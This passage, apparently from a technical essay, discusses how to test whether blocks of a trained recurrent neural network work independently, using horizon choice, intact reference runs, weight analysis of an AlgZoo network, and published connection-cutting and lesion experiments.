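It follows from the calculation above that a claim about 1,000 steps needs either a test of about 1,000 steps or a measure fine enough to justify a shorter one. In practice, three quantities determine the horizons:

- The training length. Doubling from there (1, 2, 4 and 8 times) covers a wide range with few runs, and a few shorter horizons show how the curve begins.
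- The task's longest delay between an input and the output that depends on it. At least one horizon has to extend well past this delay.
- The time between rare events. The sequences must contain such events and continue long enough afterwards for their effects to appear.

Suppose a network trained on 200-step sequences has to report a cue up to 150 steps after it appears, and a reset token occurs on average once in 1,000 steps. Reasonable horizons are 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps. Random sequences must total 2,995 steps to have a 95% chance of including the token at least once. If the token appears at step 180 of a 200-step sequence, only 20 steps remain to show its effect, so early placement matters here too.

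Longer sequences help only if they require the network to remember information for longer. Hanwen Jiang trained recurrent networks on sequences of about 1,000 tokens and tested them on sequences up to 128 times as long. On a task that required applying a fixed rule repeatedly, with feedback at every step during training, accuracy stayed nearly flat at about 42%. Another task gave the network 128 pairs to remember, followed by questions about them. Longer sequences contained more questions but no more pairs, so the network had to remember the same pairs for longer. With ordinary training, accuracy fell to 25.6% at the longest length. Lengthening the first task could leave damage to long-term memory undetected, because the task doesn't require the network to remember particular early inputs beyond its current state.

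The ranking of two networks can reverse as the sequence gets longer. In a task that combined remembering and rule-following, Hanwen Jiang's alternative training method was 3.55 percentage points worse than ordinary training at the training length but 6.98 points better at 128 times that length. In Yuhang Jiang's smallest model, recalculating the rounding scale at every step worked better than a fixed scale after 512 steps but worse after 1,536. A cut between suspected blocks could likewise do less damage than a control cut at first and more later, so the drift from both cuts needs to be plotted over the full sequence.

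Another design separates how long a cut lasts from the position in the sequence. Yuhang Jiang did this with rounding instead of cuts. The total length stayed at 2,048 tokens, and the state was rounded only during the last 512, 1,024 or more of them. Every version then predicted the same continuation. To apply this design to connections between blocks, one would start with the network intact, fix the endpoint, and vary how many steps before it the cut begins.

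### Two intact runs as a reference

A large gap at step 1,000 may be weak evidence about the blocks if the intact network amplifies every small difference. An experimenter can check for this by starting two intact copies with very slightly different hidden states, feeding them the same inputs and plotting their separation beside the divergence curve.

In the earlier case of 5% growth per step, a difference of $10^{-7}$ between two intact copies takes about 330 steps to reach a size of 1. If a cut adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction at every step, the difference it causes reaches 1 by step 81. Between steps 81 and 330, the cut network's state no longer resembles the original while the two intact copies still nearly agree, so the gap can be attributed to the cut.

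In *Complexity without chaos*, Laje and Buonomano made this kind of comparison for ten intact networks of 800 units. They trained each network to reproduce the first two seconds of the activity that a brief input pulse had set off before training. Before training, the largest Lyapunov exponent was about 7 per second, so small differences grew more than a thousandfold each second. After training, it was 0.05 within the two-second window, which was not distinguishable from zero.

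Between 8 and 10 seconds after the pulse, however, the average exponent was 2.75, meaning that small differences grew roughly 16-fold per second. Eight of the ten networks were chaotic in that period, and the other two had settled into repeating cycles. After a different, untrained pulse, the exponent was 3.05 within the first two seconds and 2.27 in the later period. The reference runs must therefore use the same inputs and time steps as the cutting test. For these networks, a large gap one second after the trained pulse would suggest that the cut caused it, whereas a gap at nine seconds might only reflect the network's sensitivity to small differences.

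Laje and Buonomano also found that outputs can stay similar even when the states differ. They added strong noise to every unit of a network trained to give a signal at 1,000 milliseconds. The activity of individual units differed visibly between trials, but the signal came at about the right time in each.

A network may respond differently to tiny and larger disturbances. In some systems small differences fade but larger ones grow, which Laje and Buonomano discuss as "stable chaos". A second pair of intact runs should therefore start as far apart as the intact and cut networks are after one step. If these two runs converge while the cut network's states stay apart from the intact network's, the drift is caused by the continuing loss of input from the other block rather than the initial disturbance.

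External input can determine whether hidden states diverge or converge. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos*, took a 228-unit LSTM trained on English text and set all of its inputs to zero. Two runs whose starting values differed by at most $10^{-7}$ in each component agreed at first, then diverged strongly. When they fed the network actual words, two runs that started far apart converged after about 70 steps. They illustrated both results with the activity of a single unit and did not cut any connections in either experiment.

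These results are a reason not to lengthen test sequences with blank input. An LSTM like this one may become chaotic during the blank stretch, and cutting almost any connection would then produce a large gap. On real text, a one-time disturbance would probably fade within about 100 steps, so a gap that lasts longer would have to come from errors that the cut keeps adding, or from a part of the state that the plotted unit did not show.

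### Testing beyond the training length

Slow drift may become visible only on sequences longer than those used in training. The intact network may also fail at those lengths, in which case the divergence curve compares two malfunctioning networks.

In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) measured perplexity separately at each position in long texts. Several recurrent language models became much worse past their training length, including versions of the widely used Mamba family trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Models trained on longer sequences held up better. They attribute the decline to hidden states that long sequences produce but that the network never encountered in training. In a small Mamba model, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) also links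 the decline to the size of the state, and to the eigenvalues that determine how quickly its contents fade.

The limit depends on the task. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) reports that Mamba's performance held up much better with additional questions about an image than with additional pieces of it. Hanwen Jiang's networks also kept their accuracy on the fixed-rule task at lengths where they lost it on the memory task. A fixed multiple of the training length therefore cannot be a general cutoff, so the experimenter has to measure the intact network's performance at every horizon and show it next to the gap.

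Once the intact network has begun to fail, a gap between it and the cut network doesn't necessarily mean the cut did damage. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that failing models depended too much on the earliest tokens of a long text. If cross-block weights carried part of that influence, cutting them could improve the predictions. Detecting that improvement would require comparing both networks' predictions with the correct answers, not only with each other.

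A short round of further training may extend the usable range. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu started training sequences from the final hidden state of a different sequence instead of from zero. After 500 such steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000 tokens kept working up to 128,000. But in a model trained from scratch to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens, the method raised accuracy on 300-token sequences only from 27% to 47%. It also changes the weights, possibly including those between blocks, so a cutting test run afterwards measures the retrained network. To relate the result to the original network, the experimenter would have to test both networks within the original training length and check that their drift curves agree.

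## Evidence from the weights alone

If every cross-block weight were exactly zero, we would know that the blocks are independent without running a cut network. Training seldom produces exact zeros, so anyone reading a trained matrix has to decide which small weights to ignore. The second-largest-number network in AlgZoo is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows what we can and can't learn from the weights alone.

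### A running maximum in two units

ARC released AlgZoo in January 2026. The 16-unit network follows the rule

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_t + U x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

with no constant offset. After ten numbers, a readout gives each of the ten positions a score, and the highest score is the answer. That makes 16 input weights, 256 recurrent weights and 160 readout weights, or 432 parameters. The accuracy of 95.3% is for random numbers from a standard normal distribution.

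With weights rounded to whole numbers, as in ARC's account, units 2 and 4, which receive almost nothing from the others, follow

$$h^2_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h^2_t + h^4_t), \qquad h^4_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - h^2_t - h^4_t)$$

where the superscripts are unit numbers. Call the sum of the two units $m_t$. Unit 2 takes over the old sum unchanged, because the sum is never negative. Unit 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds the old sum, or zero if it doesn't. The new sum is therefore

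$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \max(0,\, x_t - m_t) = \max(m_t,\, x_t)$$

which is the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative.

Unit 6 subtracts the new number from unit 2's value alone, and unit 7 subtracts it from this pair's full sum. Unit 1 then adds units 2, 4 and 6 and subtracts both unit 7 and the new number. The table shows all five units for the inputs 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order.

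| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum of 2 and 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Unit 1 takes the largest number so far, leaving out the one that arrived two steps earlier, and subtracts the current number. Its last entry, at the fourth step, leaves out 1.2, so it is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Units like this help find the second-largest number, because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

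With the units in the order 2, 4, 6, 7, 1, the rounded matrix is

$$\left(\begin{array}{cc|cc|c}1&1&0&0&0\\-1&-1&0&0&0\\\hline 1&0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\\hline 1&1&1&-1&0\end{array}\right)$$

All weights above the diagonal blocks are zero, so the dependence between blocks runs one way (the block-triangular case). The weights below the blocks are as large as those inside them. Cutting the connections between blocks in both directions would not affect units 2 and 4, but it would leave unit 6 with only the negative of the current number.

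The eigenvalues of the first block are misleading about its memory. Both are zero, so a linear network with these weights would lose any stored activity after two steps. In the ReLU network, unit 4 switches off whenever the new number is below the maximum, and unit 2 then copies its own value, which it can do indefinitely.

### What the rounding leaves out

ARC's post gives the weights of these five units only rounded to 0, +1 or −1. The rounding errors matter, but finding their sizes would require the exact weights from the released model.

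Suppose the largest of ten numbers comes first, and the other units then add 0.01 to unit 2 at every later step. Unit 2 copies its whole value forward, so the additions accumulate. After the remaining nine numbers, the stored maximum is 0.09 too high. After 99 numbers, it would be 0.99 too high. The largest of ten standard normal numbers exceeds the second-largest by about 0.54 on average, so an error of 0.09 may do little harm, but an error of 0.99 would be larger than most of the differences the network has to detect.

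A new maximum erases the accumulated error, because unit 4 adds only the difference between the new number and the stored value. The error therefore depends on how long ago the last new maximum arrived, and a test on steadily rising numbers would not reveal it. If the same leftover of 0.01 went into unit 4 instead, it would have no effect as long as each new number was more than 0.01 below the maximum, because unit 4 would stay off.

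Rounding the weights inside the block can cause as much error as ignoring the weights into it. If unit 2's weight on itself were 0.99, the stored maximum would shrink to 91% of its value after nine steps and to 37% after 99. In the trained network, leftover input from other units might compensate for this loss, in which case the intact network would hold the maximum correctly and the cut one would drift. Nobody can distinguish these cases using the rounded matrix alone.

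The general upper limit on the gap is too loose to settle the question. The two-unit block has a norm of 2, so removing an input of 0.01 per step gives a limit of 5.11 after nine steps, more than 50 times the actual error of 0.09.

Another problem is that the size of a weight in a ReLU network depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply all the weights into a unit from the input and other units by 100, and divide all the weights from it to other units and the readout by 100, the unit's activity becomes 100 times larger, but the activity of every other unit and the network's output stay the same. A weight of 1 from that unit to another becomes 0.01.

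ARC rescaled the units before reading the matrix. That is legitimate, but "almost nothing" then has to mean a weak signal, measured as the weight times the sender's usual activity, relative to the receiver's usual activity. Measuring usual activity requires running the intact network, though not the cut one. Rescaling can make a one-way connection look arbitrarily weak, but it can't hide a loop between two blocks, because the product of the weights around the loop doesn't change. Tanh units don't allow this kind of rescaling because their output has a fixed range.

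### Why the network is still only partly explained

ARC wants an explanation to provide an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from the weights. For practical purposes, the estimate should be at least as precise as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute.

Very small networks can be explained from their weights alone. AlgZoo includes a two-unit network with ten parameters that finds the smaller of two numbers. Its response is linear within each of several regions of the input plane. ARC worked out the response in each region and deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. The two units are not separate blocks, because after rescaling each receives a weight of at least 1 from the other and a weight between −1 and 0 from itself. The weights were enough for a full explanation because ARC could carry the whole calculation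 through to the output, and sorting the units into parts did not help.

The number of linear regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so they can't be checked one by one for longer sequences in the 432-parameter network. The near-isolated pair gave ARC a starting point, but ARC has not matched most of the trained units to those of the hand-built network, and it has no estimate of the 95.3% that competes with sampling. ARC calls producing such an estimate "a formidable research challenge".

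A commenter on ARC's post fitted the recurrent input to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 as a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The fit explained 99.2% of the variance, though nearer 95% for some subsets. The rounded weights predict this pattern for unit 6, because they make its recurrent input the previous maximum, now the second-largest number, just after a new maximum arrives, and the largest number at all other times. So the rounding seems to preserve the main behaviour of at least some of these units over ten steps.

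Martin Keane, another commenter, reports that "almost all ablations hurt the accuracy dramatically" and concludes that the network uses all its units. Keane gives no figures and doesn't explain how the ablations worked, so the comment is weak evidence about any particular connection. The reported result is compatible with units 2 and 4 being isolated, because they receive little but send a lot, and deleting them should break every unit that relies on the running maximum. It counts against treating the weakly coupled units as dispensable.

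Keane also studied sequences where only the two largest numbers are non-zero. The pattern of active units is quite stable in these sequences, so all the steps after the later of the two numbers combine into a single matrix. Depending on the numbers' positions, the size of that matrix's largest eigenvalue ranged from 0.76 to 1.05 when the largest number came first, and from 1.37 to 2.91 when the second-largest came first. Over those steps, a small error in the leading direction would thus shrink or stay about the same in the first case, and could nearly triple in the second. The recurrent weights are identical in both cases, so they don't determine a single growth rate.

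### Few connections and separate functions

AlgZoo is one network, and nobody controlled how strongly its parts were coupled. Béna and Goodman set the coupling deliberately in their digit-recognition networks. Each network had two densely connected modules, with a fixed fraction $p$ of the possible connections running in each direction between them.

Their modularity score $Q$ is the share of all connections that lie inside the modules, minus the share one would expect if the connections were rearranged at random. Two modules of $n$ units have $2n^2$ connections inside and $2pn^2$ between them. The share inside is therefore $1/(1+p)$, the random share is one half, and

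$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac12 = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

The table applies this to the 100-unit modules of the 2021 experiments.

| Fraction $p$ | Connections each way | $Q$ | Specialization found by Béna and Goodman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 0.11 | about 1,100 | 0.40 | One of three measures begins to rise substantially |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 | The other two begin to rise |
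| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.4999 | High |

Going from 100 connections to one changes $Q$ by only about 0.01, even though most of the specialization appears in that range. One hundred connections can be too many partly because the task only requires the modules to exchange one bit, the parity of a digit, and that many connections can carry far more.

Specialization here means that a module is more closely tied to its own digit than to the other module's. In 2021, Béna and Goodman measured this in three ways:

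- They passed each module's output through a layer of five units, froze everything up to that layer, and retrained the final readout to name one of the digits. Without the narrow layer, a retrained readout did very well even when the recurrent weights were random.
- They searched for the 5% of the weights that were best at naming a digit, and counted how many lay in each module.
- They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's hidden states remained.

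In their 2025 paper, Béna and Goodman used modules of 25 units. They kept the correlation measure and replaced the other two. For one new measure, they trained a separate network to recognize a digit from a single module. For the other, they trained a readout on both modules and recorded how much performance it lost when one module's state was masked. Even above $Q = 0.4$, all three measures showed only weak specialization. Because such different measures agree, the result is unlikely to be an artifact of one of them. However, Béna and Goodman note that $Q$ may not be the best measure of structure, and they did not systematically try alternatives.

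None of this measures independence. Two modules with no connections between them are fully independent, but neither is specialized if each receives both digits and learns to recognize them. Something close to this happened in the 2025 experiments. When both modules received both digits, module size affected specialization more than the number of connections did, and specialization appeared when a module had too few units to recognize both digits.

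The opposite case is just as easy to construct. With a single connection in each direction, a ten-thousandth of those possible, a module can be almost completely specialized in its own digit. It still needs the parity of the other digit to solve the task, and cutting the incoming connection would remove its only source of that information.

Béna and Goodman also found that the same degree of coupling led to different amounts of specialization depending on things outside the recurrent matrix:

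- If the two digits were often equal during training, the modules did not specialize, since knowing one digit already gave away the other.
- Letters drawn from a separate set for each module produced more specialization than digits drawn from the same set.
- With a shared readout, specialization was higher. With separate readouts competing for the answer, the networks often ended up with one module making the decisions, and that module had to recognize both digits.

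#### Specialization during a run

The 2025 paper also measured specialization at every time step, in networks whose modules received separate digits and fed a shared readout. The networks ran for only a few steps, so the results cover only the first moments after an input and can't show slow drift.

When the digits stayed constant and the modules were densely connected, specialization fell as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. Béna and Goodman suggest that one exchange is enough because a constant input provides all its information at once. Adding fresh noise to the image at each step made further exchanges useful, and specialization in densely connected networks then kept falling.

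In another experiment, each digit appeared out of noise at a random time. Before either appeared, neither module was specialized. Each module then began to specialize in whichever digit appeared first, even if it was the other module's digit. Once both were visible, each module specialized in its own digit, and then its specialization declined again. These shifts happened faster in networks with 100 connections than in networks with one or ten.

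The weights were fixed throughout each run, so no score computed from the weight matrix could track these shifts. The shifts suggest that cutting the connections before the modules have exchanged the parity bit would do more damage than cutting them afterwards, provided that the receiving module can store the bit.

### Groups found from activity

An interpreter can also start by grouping units that are active together, and then look for those groups in the weight matrix. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, did this with networks trained on two tasks. In one task the network decides which of two noisy stimuli has the higher average, and in the other it reports after a delay whether it received a "go" or a "no-go" signal. They correlated the activity of every pair of units and used a standard algorithm to find groups of highly correlated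 units.

In networks without recurrence, the weights largely determined the groups. When two inputs with random activity fed 100 output units, the units formed four groups, depending on whether each of a unit's two incoming weights was positive or negative. This rule became less accurate with more inputs, but the cosine similarity between two units' incoming weights still predicted very well how strongly their activity correlated. In recurrent networks, the cosine similarity between units' recurrent weights predicted this correlation poorly.

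Tanner and colleagues got better results from the Jacobian, whose rows describe how each unit responds to small changes in all the others. In 50 trained networks, they compared the similarity of its rows with the correlations in activity. Near states where the network can come to rest, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.13 on the stimulus task and 0.18 on the go task. Along the states the networks passed through during a trial, it was 0.40 on the stimulus task and 0.27 on the go task. Even the highest value, 0.40, corresponds to only 16% of the variance.

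It isn't obvious why the Jacobian helps. Under the simple rule $h_{t+1} = f(Wh_t + Ux_t + b)$, each row of the Jacobian is the corresponding row of $W$ multiplied by the slope of $f$ for that unit. This scaling doesn't change cosine similarity, so $W$ and the Jacobian would give the same values except where a unit is switched off. The improvement presumably comes from switched-off units, or from an additional term in the update rule, such as one that carries over part of each unit's old value.

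Two units can also have similar rows without a strong connection between them. Suppose two units each receive a weight of 1 from a third unit and nothing from each other. Their rows are identical, so comparing rows groups them together, but there is no connection between them to cut. The blocks in a cutting test need strong weights among their own members, and Tanner and colleagues did not look for such groups in the matrix.

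A more relevant use of the Jacobian for the cutting test is to measure its cross-block entries. These can be much smaller than the weights and change with the input, because tanh units near their limits pass on little of a small change and ReLU units that are off pass on none. But the entries describe how small changes spread, and the cut can also remove a constant signal, which may not be small.

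The input weights were about as informative as the Jacobian. In a network trained on the stimulus task, the similarity of units' input weights had a correlation of 0.51 with their joint activity, compared with 0.52 for the Jacobian in an example network on the same task. When Tanner and colleagues gave many random recurrent networks the same input weights but different recurrent weights, the patterns of joint activity still resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.47. They also found that cortical regions with similar connections from the thalamus, a relay for sensory signals, tended to be active together, with a correlation of 0.50 in mice and 0.26 in humans.

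Units can thus form a group mainly because they receive the same input, so finding such a group reveals little about which recurrent connections the network could do without. The groups still mattered for the task, since removing one group's connections to the output brought accuracy close to zero on trials where a particular stimulus was the right answer and left the other trials unaffected. This lesion left the connections between groups intact.

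Tanner and colleagues also trained one network on both tasks and found that units changed groups between tasks, so they could identify the current task from the grouping alone. A partition read from the fixed recurrent weights can match at most one of these groupings, so the cutting test would need a separate run for each task.

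## Evidence from cutting connections in trained networks

Weights and activity patterns can suggest where a network's blocks are, but finding out how the blocks behave without each other requires removing connections and running the network. Researchers have done this in several trained networks, mostly to learn what each part does rather than to measure drift.

### The two halves of a ring network on their own

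Kononov and colleagues fixed the two blocks of their 800-unit network before training. Each of the 400 input units has a preferred velocity between −1 and 1 and responds most strongly to velocities near it. Each of the 400 output units stands for a position on the ring, and the bump of activity among them marks the network's estimate of the current position. With $o$ for output and $i$ for input, the network follows

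$$h^o_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{oo}h^o_t + W_{oi}h^i_t)$$

$$h^i_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{ii}h^i_t + W_{io}h^o_t + I_t)$$

The external signal $I_t$ reaches only the input units. Velocity gets to the output units through $W_{oi}$, and $W_{io}$ carries feedback in the other direction.

The isolated runs drop both cross-block terms and $I_t$. The output population held its bumps much longer than the input population but eventually lost them too. In the example network shown, activity was stronger in one region of the ring than elsewhere, but the contrast between the two populations appeared in every successfully trained network. The text gives no step counts, so the result establishes that the output population holds activity longer, but not for how long.

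The eventual decay is weaker evidence about the memory's lifetime than it looks. On its own, the output population follows $h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{oo}h_t)$, with no constant offset. Doubling the starting bump therefore doubles every later state, so the bump has no preferred height to return to. If it shrinks by 1% per step, it does so at any height and eventually decays to nothing. Its height stays constant only if it is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step, which training is unlikely to produce.

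In the connected network, the input population can sustain the bump with a steady signal even when the position isn't changing, because some input units prefer zero velocity and receive external input when the velocity is zero. The isolated runs removed this steady signal, so the decay may partly reflect its loss. Clamping $W_{oi}h^i_t$ to its average at zero velocity would restore the signal. The run would then show how long the output population can hold a position without exchanging signals with the input population.

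A full cut would be uninformative on the task's normal inputs, because the output population would no longer receive the velocity. If the true position advances by 0.02 radians per step, a bump that stays still is off by 2 radians after 100 steps, even though the population has held its original position without error. It is more useful to cut only the feedback, $W_{io}$, and keep the connections that carry velocity.

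### A ring network trained without feedback

Kononov and colleagues removed only the feedback. They describe this as ablating the feedback pathway, but their figure captions specify that they held $W_{io}$ at zero during training, so they did not cut the connections in an already trained network. The resulting network could still integrate velocity to some degree, but its output activity drifted and its position estimate quickly became inaccurate.

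The two networks moved the bump in nearly the same way. Kononov and colleagues fed each one a steadily rising velocity and recorded the signal $W_{oi}h^i_t$ that reached each output unit. When they sorted the output units by the velocity at which this signal peaked, the same orderly pattern appeared with and without feedback. Evidently, a network can learn to push the bump around the ring without feedback.

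They conclude that feedback instead makes the input population part of a larger circuit that actively stabilizes the bump. Their main evidence is another pair of isolated runs, with all cross-block connections removed. The output population lost its activity much faster in the network trained without feedback than in the fully connected network.

But neither population received feedback in those runs, so the difference must come from the weights inside the output population, $W_{oo}$. Its direction is also somewhat surprising, because if the fully connected network relied on feedback to hold its bump, one would expect its output population to do worse alone than one trained without feedback. Perhaps feedback helped training find a better $W_{oo}$. The difference may also be due to chance, since the paper reports that the contrast between input and output populations was consistent across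 networks but doesn't report this for the effect of feedback. Feedback could still stabilize the bump during a run, but the isolated runs are not evidence that it does.

Like the isolated runs, training a network without feedback doesn't compare the same network on the same input before and after a cut. The networks trained with and without feedback have different weights everywhere, so the extra drift combines the effects of missing feedback and different training. To separate these effects, one would set $W_{io}$ to zero in the fully trained network, feed both versions the same velocities and plot the position error at each step. If the cut version drifted no more than the original, the feedback would matter only during training.

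The study makes one comparison of a trained network before and after a change on the same input, although the change removes nothing. Kononov and colleagues shuffled the order of the output units, so that the signals from the input population no longer matched the layout of the ring. On the rising velocity input, the original network moved its bump smoothly, but the shuffled one failed to integrate and became chaotic. Shuffling leaves the sizes of the weights unchanged, so the position estimate depends on which units the cross-block weights connect, and one could not predict the collapse from the total strength of those weights.

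### Stopping the switches in a noise-driven network

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) ran the published experiment that comes closest to the full procedure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, they trained ReLU networks to generate random sequences like those of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model jumps between a few hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at every step, with probabilities that depend on its current state. The simplest version has two states, each emitting its own symbol 99% of the time, and changes state with probability 0.05 per step. The network had 150 units, and its only input was fresh random noise. They trained it on sequences of 100 steps until its outputs had similar statistics to the model's.

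Without noise, the trained network settles into a single resting state. Noise keeps its activity circulating between two regions, one for each symbol, where it moves slowly. Torre and colleagues traced the switches between regions to six "kick" neurons, three for each direction. Two larger populations accumulate the noise. Each excites itself and one triplet of kick neurons, and inhibits the other population and the other triplet. The triplet for the next switch stays off until the accumulated noise raises its input above zero. It then turns on, and the activity moves to the other region almost regardless of further noise.

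To test this account, they multiplied either the activity of the kick neurons or the noise drive to those neurons by a factor. They started the intact and altered networks from the same states, gave them identical noise and ran them for 60 steps. The intact network switched between regions, but setting either the activity or the drive to zero trapped the network in the region where it started. Similar interventions on neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations did not stop the switching. Doubling the kick neurons' activity or noise drive made the network overshoot the opposite region.

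The paper describes the intervention on the noise drive in one place as suppressing the input that the kick neurons receive from the accumulating populations, and in another as removing the input noise to those populations. Only the first would cut recurrent connections. If Torre and colleagues removed the input noise, they left every connection in place, and their result concerns an external signal.

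The intact and altered networks had to receive identical noise, because with different noise, much of the gap between them could have been due to chance. When 30 intact runs of a related network started from the same slow region, each with its own noise, they spread apart. Some left the region and others fell back into it.

#### Would a shorter run have shown anything?

At a rate of 0.05 per step, the average wait for a switch is 20 steps, and the probability of seeing none in $t$ steps is $0.95^t$. This is 60% for 10 steps, 36% for 20 steps and 5% for 60 steps. In a single run of 10 steps, the intact network would usually not switch either, so cutting the connections would seem to have no effect. A run needs about 60 steps to have a 95% chance of including a switch.

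Many short runs can replace a long one if the chance of a switch doesn't depend on the past. In that case, 20 intact runs of 10 steps would contain about ten switches in total, compared with none after the intervention. But noise has to build up in this network before it switches, and Torre and colleagues describe its switching as nearly periodic. If every run starts deep inside a slow region, the noise may not have time to build up in 10 steps, however many runs there are.

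Choosing a better starting state would help more. Torre and colleagues started the network from different states and measured how many steps it took on average for its most likely output to change. It took 2 to 8 steps from the zones where the kick neurons are close to turning on, so a ten-step run from there would probably reveal the effect.

Measuring the hidden states instead of the output would not reveal the effect of silencing neurons any earlier. While a ReLU neuron is off, its output is exactly zero, so silencing it changes nothing. If the experimenter silences only the triplet for the next switch, the two runs are identical until those neurons would have turned on. If the runs end before then, even a more sensitive measurement can't detect a difference.

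Sixty steps are also too few to establish that switching has stopped permanently. If the intervention had only lowered the switching rate from 0.05 to 0.005, 74% of runs of this length would contain no switch. Torre and colleagues have separate evidence for a complete stop. When they set the factor to zero, the pairs of eigenvalues associated with the circulating activity disappeared from the network's Jacobian, which fits a return to the single resting state.

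The experiment has a shared start, identical inputs, a free run and a control, but it doesn't test whether two blocks are independent. The natural blocks are the two loops, each made up of a noise-accumulating population and the triplet it excites. The connections from a population to its own triplet are inside a loop, so removing them breaks up the block. The connections between the loops are inhibitory, and the paper doesn't report a separate test of them. The paper also shows the runs as paths in a two-dimensional projection and doesn't plot distance against time.

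### Cutting feedback during part of a trial

Zhou, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*, cut connections between two modules of trained networks, in only one direction and for only part of each trial. In the task, which the group had also given to monkeys, a pattern of moving dots appears, followed after a delay by a second pattern. The network has to judge whether the two directions of motion belong to the same category.

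Each network had 100 recurrent units in two equal modules. One module, modelled on the lateral intraparietal area (a region of parietal cortex), received the motion signal. The other, modelled on the prefrontal cortex, sent the decision to the output. Connections between the modules were sparser than those within them and came only from excitatory units. Of 50 networks with different random starting weights, 41 learned the task, with an accuracy of 99.9%.

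Zhou and colleagues weakened the connections from the prefrontal to the parietal module while the second pattern was visible, in steps from no reduction to complete removal. They then measured how well activity in the parietal module distinguished matches from non-matches. In 17 of the 41 networks, the size of the cut corresponded significantly to the size of its effect on this measure. If the significance threshold was 5%, chance alone would produce about two such networks.

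The other 24 networks showed no significant effect, although they had the same architecture and had learned the same task in the same way. The same cutting test may therefore give different results on different trained networks. To make a claim about a type of network rather than one set of weights, an experimenter has to repeat the test across several training runs.

The experiment also can't show whether the two modules hold the memory jointly, as the pair of units in the linear theory did. The connections were intact while the network categorized the first pattern and remembered it through the delay before the second, which lasted one second in the monkeys' version. One could test for joint memory by cutting the connections at the start of the delay and varying the delay's length.

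Drift is also harder to measure in these networks because their connections have short-term plasticity, meaning a connection's effective strength changes with recent activity. The connections can therefore store part of the memory. Two runs could have identical unit activities at one step and still separate later because their connection strengths differ. A distance computed from the units alone would miss this difference, so the experimenter would have to include the connection strengths in the state.

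Weakening the connections by degrees is a useful addition to cutting them completely. If the effect is roughly linear, removing half of the cross-block signal produces about half the gap that a full cut does. A sudden jump in the gap suggests a threshold. For example, the earlier unit turns on at 0.5 and receives 0.495 from its own block and 0.01 from another. If the link between the blocks loses 40% of its strength, the total input is 0.501 and the unit still turns on. If the link loses 60%, the total is 0.499 and the unit stays off.

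Zhou and colleagues also silenced prefrontal units, with a better-matched control than in most such experiments. They ranked the units by how nonlinearly each one combined the categories of the two patterns, and split them in half. Silencing the more nonlinear half harmed the decisions more at every level of silencing. The halves had equal numbers of units and practically the same average activity, so neither explains the difference. The result held when they left out the units that connect directly to the output. However, this experiment tested the units, not the connections between the modules.

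A cut can also have a small effect because one block contributes nothing to the task. When Zhou and colleagues restricted the connections between modules too severely while developing their design, some networks solved the whole task inside one module. Cutting the remaining connections in such a network might do little harm. The experimenter therefore has to check what each block contributes before treating a small gap as evidence of two independent parts.

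### Removing a whole group of units

Lesioning an entire group of units tests something different from cutting the connections between groups. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks on 15 tasks. In one task, the network has to remember the direction of a stimulus and report it after a delay. In another, it has to report the opposite direction. They grouped units by how much each unit's activity varied between stimuli during each phase of each task, rather than by blocks in the weight matrix.

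Driscoll and colleagues lesioned a group of units in a 128-unit network by setting all of the group's outgoing weights to zero for the whole trial, including those between its own members and those to the readout. The rest of the network then ran as if the group did not exist, so the lesion shows what the other units can do without the group, but not what the group can do alone. A cut between blocks would preserve the connections within the group and from the group to the readout.

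One group of units was active mainly while the network reported a remembered direction, and removing it impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. Removing another group affected tasks that require the opposite direction but hardly changed the activity in tasks that require the same direction. Driscoll and colleagues found this selectivity surprising because every unit could connect to every other and nothing in the training was designed to produce modules.

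The unaffected tasks serve as a control, since a lesion that disrupted the network in general would have harmed them too. They also help with the problem of lost constants. The units use the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which is 0.69 for an input of zero and always positive, so even an idle unit can send a steady signal that the lesion removes. Training penalized activity, which probably kept these signals small, and the surviving tasks apparently did not depend on them. However, comparing tasks does not show that removing a random group of units of the same size would have been less selective.

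#### An effect that waits for its phase of the task

In the memory tasks, removing the delayed-response group barely changed the activity while the stimulus was visible. But during the response phase, the activity did not move into the directions that the readout uses. This phase begins between 0.7 and 3.9 seconds of simulated time after the start of a trial, depending on how long the earlier phases last. A test that ended before the response phase could have made the group look unnecessary.

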